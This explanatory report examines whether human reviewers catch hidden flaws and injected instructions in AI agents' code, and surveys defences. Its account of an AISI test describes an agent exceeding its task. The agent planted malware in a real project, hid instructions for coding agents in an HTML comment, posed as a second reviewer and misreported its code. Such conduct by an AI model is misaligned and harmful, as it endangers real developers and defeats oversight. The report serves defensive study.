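Both flaws come from failing to check what a user enters, and both are easy to fix. But while 52 of 80 people found the SQL injection, only 14 of 66 found the negative-number flaw. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, as did 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw. The other 60 people never found the flaw in their version.

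The difference probably arises because security textbooks commonly cover SQL injection, so reviewers recognise it on sight. To find the other flaw, they had to imagine what a dishonest employee might type. Hidden behaviour is therefore harder to catch, since someone who wants to hide a flaw can avoid the textbook examples.

Reviewers' understanding of their job also affects what they catch. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code wrote private details to a log file when an error occurred and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers gave four groups different instructions.

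| Instructions | People | Found the leak to the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist made for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking people to look for security problems made them much more likely to find the two flaws. The checklists made no significant further difference, even though both had items that pointed to the flaws. Several people in the group without security instructions said they had been looking at other things, such as readability. One assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment.

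Neither experiment included a version without vulnerabilities, so we don't know how many false alarms the security instructions caused. The participants were also volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and people may be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the researchers hadn't disguised the flaws, and nobody argued that the code was fine.

In real projects, it is easier to count what reviewers catch than what they miss. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. Earlier research that Braz and colleagues cite found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws.

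### The xz backdoor

The best-known recent backdoor, in XZ Utils, got past the people who might have reviewed it. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. A contributor who used the name Jia Tan did routine work on it for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan added code that would have let an attacker into some computers through SSH, the standard way to log in to a machine remotely.

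*CyberDual* (2026) describes how the backdoor arrived in ordinary maintenance commits and how an engineer found it by chance while investigating slow SSH logins and errors from a memory-checking tool. Most Linux users hadn't yet received the affected versions.

Reading the project's public code would not have revealed the whole backdoor. Part of it was in files that looked like test data, and the step that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public code. The backdoor's author was also one of the project's reviewers.

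Two other cases came to light in a similar way. A comparison of checksums exposed the altered Linux code in 2003, and unexpected network connections led Koi Security to GlassWorm. In all three cases, somebody read the code only after noticing that a system was behaving oddly. This doesn't prove that review rarely works, because a backdoor that a reviewer rejects early is unlikely to become well known.

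### How much agent-written code do people read?

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the pull requests of 2,860 public GitHub projects that used both agents and human programmers. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no recorded human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which was about 14%.

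How reassuring that is depends on who did the reviewing. The table shows who took part in the reviews, averaged across projects over the whole period. Its figures for no human review are higher than those for February 2026 because it includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

| Who reviewed the change | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
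| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who started the agent counts as a reviewer, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent human review, compared with 48% of people's. If that person counts as the author, the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible.

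Whether the person who started the agent or somebody else should review the code depends on what could go wrong. If the agent has hidden something, the person who started it can catch the problem because they didn't write the code. But if that person gave the agent a bad idea, somebody else needs to look. The person who started the agent may also be in a hurry to finish the task.

Projects that merged some changes without review left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes. Skipping review of tests is a sensible way to save time if the main worry is honest mistakes, because users never run the tests. It is riskier if someone is hiding code, as happened with the xz backdoor, which was partly hidden in test files.

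*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest. People helped review only about 16% of the total.

But many of these agents worked in projects that review few pull requests from anyone. Within the same projects, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no review. By the researchers' counts, a person had reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

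In these projects, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments included detailed criticism, but also remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so counting them all as review would probably still overstate how much code people examined.

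*On Autopilot?* (2026) found even less outside review of changes that a person and an AI tool had made together. Of the merged changes, 79% had received no reviews or comments from anyone else. Many of these may have been for small, easy tasks.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

These studies measured how long a pull request waited, including nights, meetings and lunch breaks, rather than how long people spent reading it. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median agent pull request was merged after about 20 minutes in May 2025 and after two to three hours by early 2026. The median wait for people's pull requests rose from about five hours to eight.

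The evidence conflicts on whether agents' code gets more discussion in review than people's code. In that study, half of the agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests drew more comments, though projects also merged them faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. The studies used different projects and definitions of AI-written code, and more discussion can mean either closer attention or worse code.

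*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people become less careful with practice. It compares the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub in 2025, a total of 11,429 reviews. The table compares the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, except for waiting time, where it compares the first and second halves.

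| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait for the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The pull requests didn't get smaller, so easier work is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general either, since the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' changes rose. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports almost the same rise in approvals with experience, though it may have used much of the same data.

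Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation, where people pay less attention after many uneventful reviews. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems will both approve more and comment less. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They did find that approvals rose more closely with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, which counts against the idea that the agents simply improved over those months. However, people may also have learned with experience which tasks to give an agent.

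These studies show that many reviews of agents' code are brief, and that often the only human reviewer is the person who asked for the change. None of them counted the flaws that reviewers missed, so they don't show whether reviewers miss more flaws when there is more code.

### A bug fix with malware inside

In July 2026, an agent hid malware in a pull request to a real project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test as a security exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network and find protected data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

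In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block help with hacking. It hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), some agents working on the harder of two networks also got the prompt for the easier one by mistake, which made the intended way in seem off limits. AISI doesn't think the error fully explains what happened, because some agents did similar things with the correct instructions.

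Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the most serious run used Mythos 5 and lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for terms related to the fictional network and came across a real developer with no connection to the test. It wrongly concluded that infecting one of the developer's projects, a network scanner called myNetwork, would get it into the simulated network.

The agent created a GitHub account and submitted a bug fix that also contained a dropper, a small program that downloads and runs other harmful software. The agent tried three versions of the hidden code during the run. Some of it was designed not to run during automatic tests, and one version made the installation look successful while it fetched another script.

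The agent also tried to influence other AI tools. It filed a bug report on another of the developer's projects and hid instructions in it for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to download and run a script. The instructions were in an HTML comment, which doesn't appear on the web page but is still in the text that a program receives, so a coding agent would have read instructions that a person viewing the page wouldn't see.

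### The student who didn't believe it

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was the first to notice the pull request. Reuters (2026) reports that he was looking for projects to contribute to. He posted a public warning that the change contained "a hidden malware dropper".

The agent replied from its account that the change was harmless. It then used a second account, under the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt, to say she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes a summary of the model's reasoning, which includes a plan to post this review a few minutes later so it would look like independent feedback. The agent also sent the project's maintainers five file transfers under false names. Two contained malware, and the agent used the other three to press for the change to be accepted. AISI couldn't tell whether anyone opened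 the transfers.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, another Anthropic model, to help him assess it. The test and Claude's assessment both confirmed his suspicion. The accounts differ on whether he ran the code before or after his first warning. The test briefly let the agent run commands inside the isolated environment, but the agent didn't get out or obtain any passwords.

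After the malware was discovered, the agent edited its earlier posts, rewrote its change history and claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing. The maintainer rejected the pull request "for security reasons".

AISI learned of this separately. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and later told GitHub and the people affected. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

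### Did the agent know that the people were real?

At some points the agent's written reasoning suggested that it recognised it was acting in the real world, and at others that it believed it was still inside the test. AISI describes the evidence as mixed and says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

This matters for judging the agent's intent, because deceiving a fictional character in a hacking exercise is very different from deceiving a real student. It matters less for judging the review, because Demir and the maintainer would have faced the same code and the same false accounts either way.

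Observers also disagree about how surprising the behaviour was. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that AISI called it the first time it had seen such severe deception of a real person without prompting. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier concluded from the published instructions that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. Both criticisms concern why the agent acted as it did, and neither makes the pull request easier to catch.

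### Was this a success for human review?

In one sense, people did catch the hidden behaviour. Two people reached the right conclusion, the project never accepted the code, and the false accounts didn't change the outcome. AISI has found no real-world harm.

Harmful code got further when nobody had to approve it. In another run, an agent placed harmful code where Dependabot, GitHub's automatic tool for keeping projects up to date, would process it. The code ran in at least 53 of GitHub's isolated environments, though AISI found no sign that it escaped. In a separate test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the main registry for Python code, and the package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. Gooding contrasts that case with myNetwork, where a person had to agree first.

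But AISI warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. Demir's case supports this. He was a stranger to the project who came across it while looking for something to put on his résumé, and the false accounts made him doubt his own judgement. In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but the maintainer had Demir's public warning, and we don't know what the maintainer would have done without it.

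AISI also credits "caution around AI-generated code". That can't explain Demir's part, because he thought he was arguing with a human.

The agent made mistakes too. It targeted a project unrelated to its task, and its hidden code was recognisable as malware on close inspection. Underhanded code in the style of the contests, with a flaw that looks like a typing error, would have been much harder to prove malicious. A malicious change would also have been much harder to catch in a project that gets dozens of pull requests a day and has no curious visitors. We can't estimate from one failed attempt how often others will fail, but a single agent can make many attempts with little effort, and reviewers have to catch all of them.

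### Concealment, mistakes and code that is hard to read

The myNetwork pull request differs from most bad code that agents write, which isn't arranged to keep reviewers from noticing its flaws. An agent that forgets to reject negative numbers has made an honest error. If an agent submits 2,000 tangled lines for a simple task, a reviewer may miss a flaw that nobody hid. Concealment requires something more, such as code that stays inactive during tests or a description that leaves out what the change does.

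A reviewer often can't tell from the code alone whether harmful code is deliberate or accidental. The agent took advantage of this when it claimed the malware was an accidental leftover. The contests similarly rewarded flaws that could pass for a beginner's mistake. The best evidence against the agent's excuse came from outside the code. It had used a second account to vouch for itself and had edited its posts after Demir's warning. AISI could also read the plans in the agent's reasoning, which the maintainer couldn't.

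The maintainer could reject the change without knowing whether it was deliberate, because a malware dropper is harmful even if it was added by accident. Intent matters more in deciding what to do next. If the cause was an honest error, it is usually enough to fix the error and look for similar ones. If the code is merely hard to read, the reviewer can send it back to its author to simplify. If the behaviour was hidden deliberately, someone has to recheck everything the same account or agent has contributed, including the changes that looked fine.

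Braz and her colleagues tested reviewers on the kinds of flaws that honest programmers make, and the GitHub studies counted reviews of mostly routine work. The public evidence on whether human reviewers catch deliberate concealment by an agent is mainly one pull request, which a student happened to read.

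## Which defences work against which kind of difference?

Each kind of difference needs its own defences. For example, a banner warning of invisible characters doesn't help a reviewer who overlooks a missing comma, and a compiler warning about the missing comma doesn't stop an agent from following a harmful README. Defences against differences in how code is displayed are the most developed, because software makers have been working on them since 2021.

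### What changed after Trojan Source

Boucher and Anderson contacted 19 companies and organisations and gave them 99 days before making the problem public. All 19 confirmed they had received the report, and nine committed to releasing a patch. Security teams tended to close the report at once because it didn't resemble a well-known kind of flaw. Naming a specific product at risk worked better.

Their paper lists these responses:

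| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Stops with an error if a file contains direction controls |
| GCC, the GNU compilers | Warn about misuse by default |
| LLVM, the project behind Apple's compiler | Added checks to a separate tool, but no compiler warning, to avoid slowing the compiler down |
| Java | No change; the team considered it a problem for code editors |
| GitHub | Shows a banner and makes the controls visible |
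| Bitbucket | Makes the controls visible |
| GitLab, VS Code | Make the controls and possible homoglyphs visible |
| Emacs | Highlights suspected misuse |

An error stops the build until someone deals with the character, whereas a banner works only if the reviewer acts on it. GitHub announced a banner for direction controls in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* and introduced one for hidden text in general on 1 May 2025 (GitHub, 2025). Neither announcement gives figures for how often a banner leads a reviewer to a real problem.

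The 2025 announcement warns that hidden characters can cause code to be misinterpreted "especially by AI". It advises people to open the file in an editor such as VS Code, which highlights hidden characters by default, and to check that the characters are necessary. In 2024 the Unicode Consortium named VS Code as an editor that marks variation selectors, but Makari saw no sign of GlassWorm's variation selectors in VS Code or on GitHub. VS Code's highlighting may depend on its version, its settings or how the characters are arranged.

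Neither banner covers a visible letter from the wrong alphabet. The blog post *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), from the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, describes how contributor James Fuller tested the project's reviewers with such a letter. He submitted a large clean-up of some scripts in which he had replaced one letter of a web address with a look-alike. No reviewer or automatic check caught it. GitHub marks such a line as changed, but the old and new versions look identical, so a reviewer can't see what the change is. Gitea, a rival to GitHub, displays a warning in a similar case.

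This is only one change in one project, but it is a rare test of real reviewers who didn't know there was anything to find. The project responded with an automatic check that rejects any character outside the basic English set, except a short list of approved characters and files. GitHub told the project it was working on a fix.

### Should the compiler or the screen change?

A reasonable argument for the Java team's position is that a compiler's job is to compile, and that separate tools can check for suspicious code without slowing the compiler down. Boucher and Anderson reply that a default check in the compiler protects far more people. They also point out that most C compilers already warn about the unsafe function `gets`, so warning about a dangerous character would be nothing new.

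In *On "Trojan Source" Attacks* (2021), Russ Cox, a leading developer of the Go language, objected to almost every part of the paper. He listed earlier public examples of the trick in four languages, the oldest from 2017. He also doubted that the trick gave attackers much, because anyone who can change a project's code has subtler options that are easier to deny, and many projects accept changes with barely any review. In an earlier attack on the JavaScript package event-stream, the harmful code was written in plain characters, in a compressed file that hardly anyone would read.

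Cox's main argument is that fixing compilers isn't enough, because many other programs also act on text files that allow comments or quoted strings. Rust's compiler began to reject direction controls on the day he wrote, but as far as he could tell, Rust's build tool still accepted them in its configuration file. He named about ten other build files with the same weakness. Most projects use one review site and a few editors, so he thought it made more sense to fix those.

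Coding agents have made this argument stronger. No compiler processes an AGENTS.md file or an agent's tool descriptions, so a stricter compiler couldn't have prevented the demonstrations with Cursor and Windsurf. But a better display protects only people who look at it, while a compiler processes every source file it builds. GlassWorm's operators forced their changes into projects without review, and most developers never read the libraries they install. Cox also wrote that any editor that colours comments would expose the paper's examples, but Boucher and Anderson found that colouring gave mixed results.

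The two approaches are compatible, and software makers have adopted both. Neither side expects reviewers to solve the problem by looking harder. In Scientific American, Cappos similarly blames inadequate security tools rather than careless maintainers for GlassWorm.

### What a ban costs people who write in other scripts

The simplest defence is for programming languages to ban direction controls altogether. Boucher and Anderson think this would be enough in most settings, but they prefer to ban only controls left unclosed in a comment or string, because people who write comments in Arabic or Hebrew have legitimate uses for the rest. A program that has to print a direction control can use an escape sequence, such as `\u202B`, which represents it in ordinary characters.

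In 2021, the Unicode Consortium set up a group to work on source code, and it published a first draft of its guidance in late 2022 (Honermann, 2022, *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS*). The finished standard, UTS #55, rejects a ban on direction controls in source code. One of its examples shows how replacing them with escape sequences can mislead readers. An Arabic string that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" needs direction controls to display correctly. If the programmer writes them as escape sequences, the finished program shows the right sentence, but to someone who reads Arabic, the line of source code seems to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

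A ban would also miss some cases. The Unicode Consortium describes a loop that appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from the first letter to the last. The file contains no control characters, but it stores the two letters in the opposite order, so the loop does nothing. In another example, an editor shows a comment with a safety check on the line below. The editor treats the character between them as a line break, but the compiler does not, so it reads the check as part of the comment and ignores it.

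The standard mainly recommends changing how editors arrange a line. An editor should first split the line into the units of the programming language, such as names, operators and the contents of a comment. It should then lay these out in a fixed order and apply the rules for Arabic or Hebrew only within each unit. Text in a comment then can't appear to move outside it, whatever control characters the comment contains. Visual Studio and VS Code already work almost exactly this way. The change also helps when there is no attack, because in an ordinary editor, translating one message into Hebrew can split the string on screen and swap the values that follow it.

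For homoglyphs, the standard advises against highlighting every letter that resembles an English one. A Russian programmer would see so many warnings that they would turn them off, even though people who switch between keyboards are the most likely to type the wrong letter by accident. A companion standard, UTS #39, describes a better method, in which software converts each name to a "skeleton" by replacing look-alike characters with the same character, then warns when two different names have the same skeleton. The two versions of `sayHello` would trigger a warning, but a Russian name that resembles no other name in the code would not. Rust's compiler compares all the names in a package this way.

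This method wouldn't have caught the curl change, because the altered letter was in a web address, not a name. Curl's own check would catch it but suits only a project written almost entirely in English letters.

Deleting invisible characters can also change what a text says. The Persian word for "update" contains an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. Without it, the word becomes the man's name Behrooz. A filter that removed the character would therefore pass the name to a language model instead of the intended word.

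### Tests, scanners and plainer code

Changing how code is displayed doesn't help against underhanded code, because everything in it is already visible. The best-measured defences are simple ones, such as Wheeler's five low-effort checks, which by his estimate would expose 30 of 40 vote-counting programs. A project can also ban the confusing patterns that Gopstein and colleagues tested, which makes honest code easier to read and leaves an attacker fewer places to hide something. But a style rule can't stop a program like Meacham's, because every line is plain and the flaw is in the design.

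Asking reviewers to look for security problems also takes almost no effort, and it made a large difference in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

Tests tend to miss behaviour that depends on an unusual condition, because they run a program only on inputs that somebody has chosen. Static analysis tools examine code without running it and can cover branches that no test reaches, but they mostly look for known kinds of mistakes. Thornton's models performed best with a scanner's findings added, but only on flaws that scanners were known to detect.

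Running code in an isolated environment can expose real malware, as it did when Demir tested the myNetwork change. Comments and reassuring names don't affect this evidence, because the observer watches what the program does. However, a malicious program may do nothing harmful while it is being observed.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification can rule out some bad behaviour completely. Someone states a property that a program should have, and a person or a model writes a mathematical proof that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Until recently these proofs took years of expert work, so very few programs had them.

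Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs build on fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different inputs of 100 bytes alone. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes for 239 of the entry points that these tests use.

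The proofs are about the compiled code, and the checker ignores how the source looks, so reordered text, look-alike names and false comments can't affect its result.

But each proof shows only that the program finishes normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own built-in checks. The proof also applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux, and a real computer may differ from that model.

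Much underhanded code would satisfy this property. Meacham's program can leave traces of the blacked-out text without crashing, and the altered Linux line made someone an administrator without misusing memory. A proof would be more likely to catch contest entries that write past the end of a block of memory, depending on how strictly the proof separates neighbouring data.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann would rather have a proof than a human review of AI-written code. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes an invalid proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The person then has to read only the specification, which states what the program should do, instead of all the code.

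This would make review much shorter, but the person still has to think of the right property. In the program for buying holidays, the property "the cost is never negative" would have exposed the flaw. But an author who overlooked negative numbers, as most reviewers did, would probably leave this property out. People can also misread a specification. If a model gives a weak property an impressive name such as `payments_are_safe`, the checker will confirm that the property holds, but not that the name describes it accurately.

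### Can a filter keep instructions from the model?

A difference of influence can occur even if the program is flawless, so tests and proofs of the program do not address it. One defence is to remove suspicious text before the model receives it.

Graves considers filtering at the tokenizer the most robust option against invisible messages, because the characters then never reach the model. To avoid damaging legitimate text, the filter should target the patterns people use to encode messages. But a filter can also be too narrow. OpenAI appears to have removed tag characters, but GPT-5.2 still followed messages in another set of invisible characters.

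Graves also suggests watching what the model does with its tools. Models that followed a hidden message had typically written a short program to decode it. An agent that starts decoding invisible characters while fixing a bug is doing something unusual, so its software could stop and ask the user.

Filters work much less well on ordinary words. Rashidi's keyword filter let half of the harmful techniques through, although it raised no false alarms on 25 harmless tool descriptions. With so few descriptions, the true rate of false alarms could still be about one in ten. An attacker can reword a sentence until it passes. A stricter filter would start to block legitimate instructions, because a sentence like "Run the setup script first" can be good advice in one project and an attack in another.

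### Showing people what the model gets

Rashidi proposes that approval dialogs be "byte-faithful", meaning that they show everything the model will receive. A dialog could do this without printing raw bytes by showing a visible marker for each invisible character, as the Unicode Consortium recommends for editors, and displaying long descriptions in full.

A faithful dialog would have revealed the one technique in Rashidi's test that the approval view did not show. Since a server can change its description later, the software would also have to ask for approval again after every change. The Model Context Protocol lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but Rashidi explains that this notice only prompts the software to fetch the new list.

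The proposal removes the difference of display but can't make anyone read the text. If the dialog appears after every small update, people may start clicking "allow" out of habit. It would help to show only what has changed since the last approval, as a code review does. Rashidi didn't test any version of the dialog on people.

### Treating instruction files as code

A project can require the same review for AGENTS.md and rules files as for its code. Besides checking that the advice is accurate, reviewers should look at the characters stored in the file and ask what an agent would do after reading each sentence.

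No published study measures how well careful review works, but the known cases give some idea. It might have caught the README in the AI Now Institute's demonstration, where all the text was visible. It would have caught the rules file in Pillar Security's demonstration only if the reviewers' software showed hidden characters. It couldn't have caught the file in the Downloads folder, which never went through a review, or the one that a malicious library wrote during NVIDIA's demonstration.

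Those last two cases suggest a stricter rule: an agent should follow an instruction file only if it is in an approved version of the project. It could ignore any others or ask about them. The rule would be inconvenient for people who write quick notes for their own agents, and it wouldn't cover READMEs, error messages and other text that an agent reads while working.

### Limiting what the agent can do

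Some harmful text will get through, so what an agent can do after reading it also matters. Rashidi points out that a coding agent often has access to unpublished code, passwords for cloud services and keys for other computers, and permission to run commands. An attacker may only need to ask for these things and give a plausible reason.

An agent that runs in an isolated environment without those keys can't hand them over, however persuasive the text is. If Claude Code had run in an empty environment during the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker would have gained very little. Blocking unknown internet addresses would probably have stopped the attack earlier, when the setup script tried to fetch its command.

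This kind of limit doesn't require anyone to recognise the harmful text, and it works equally well for visible and invisible instructions. There is also some practical evidence for it. Forever Security's product stopped a malicious installation after the agent had accepted the instruction, and GitHub's isolated environments apparently contained the code that an agent planted during AISI's test. The same test, in which the agents had live internet access, also shows what can happen without such limits.

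Limits make agents less useful, because agents need to install libraries and run programs. If the software asks for permission at every step, users may approve without reading or turn the prompts off. It is probably better to block a few serious actions completely, such as changing settings for the whole computer, and allow routine ones without asking.

Isolation also doesn't make the code an agent writes safe. In Pillar's demonstration, the harmful script was in the web page that the user had asked the agent to write, so no limit on the agent's commands would have kept it out, and somebody still had to check the page.

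### When does a second reader help?

A person and a model can catch each other's mistakes if they miss different flaws. Suppose a person misses 40 out of 100 flaws and a model misses 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about 12 of the same flaws. If the model misses only flaws that the person also misses, both will miss the same 30.

When code looks different on screen from the stored text, a human reviewer and a model should have very different blind spots, provided that the model receives the stored text. But a model may silently correct a look-alike letter, so a simple character check is more reliable than a model for catching these differences.

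With underhanded code, it is harder to predict how much the mistakes of models and programmers will overlap. Some may coincide, since both tend to find the same spots in code surprising. Ordinary tools may add more variety to the review, as the compiler did with the vote counters that Horn's judges liked best.

The benefit of having two readers disappears if the person reads only the model's summary, because the person then can't catch anything the summary leaves out. This is especially risky for differences of influence, because the same text can change both what an agent does and what it reports. The instructions in Pillar's and NVIDIA's demonstrations covered both.

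It is safer for the person to form an opinion of the change before reading the model's. The model should also point to particular lines and make claims that the person can check, instead of giving a general verdict. Comments about specific bugs helped the developers in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues. A model that only reviews doesn't need permission to run commands outside an isolated environment, and its review shouldn't take place in the agent session that wrote the code. A separate review without the author's description also guards against misleading context.

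Demir's review of the myNetwork change had most of these features, which gave him evidence that didn't depend on the agent's false assurances.

The table brings together the main defences and the evidence for them.

| Difference | Defence | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Compiler errors and warnings | Rust rejects direction controls and GCC warns about misuse | Files that no compiler reads; other invisible characters |
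| Display | Visible markers and banners | Several editors and all three code-hosting sites added them; no figures on whether reviewers act on them | Changes that nobody looks at; look-alike letters in web addresses |
| Display | A list of permitted characters | Curl adopted one after its reviewers missed a look-alike letter | Hard to use in projects with many scripts |
| Understanding | Compiler warnings and simple coding rules | Wheeler's five checks would catch 30 of 40 contest entries | Flaws made of ordinary, readable code |
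| Understanding | Running code in isolation | Confirmed the malware in the myNetwork pull request | Behaviour that waits for a rare condition |
| Understanding | Machine-checked proof | Proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Anything outside the stated property |
| Influence | Filtering the model's input | One filter stopped 4 of 8 techniques | Harmful instructions in ordinary words |
| Influence | Showing people the model's full input | Proposed, but not tested on people | Text that people see and don't read |
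| Influence | Reviewing instruction files as code | No measurements | Files that arrive without a review |
| Influence | Limiting the agent's access and actions | Blocked a malicious package on a customer's computer | Harmful code that the agent writes as part of its job |
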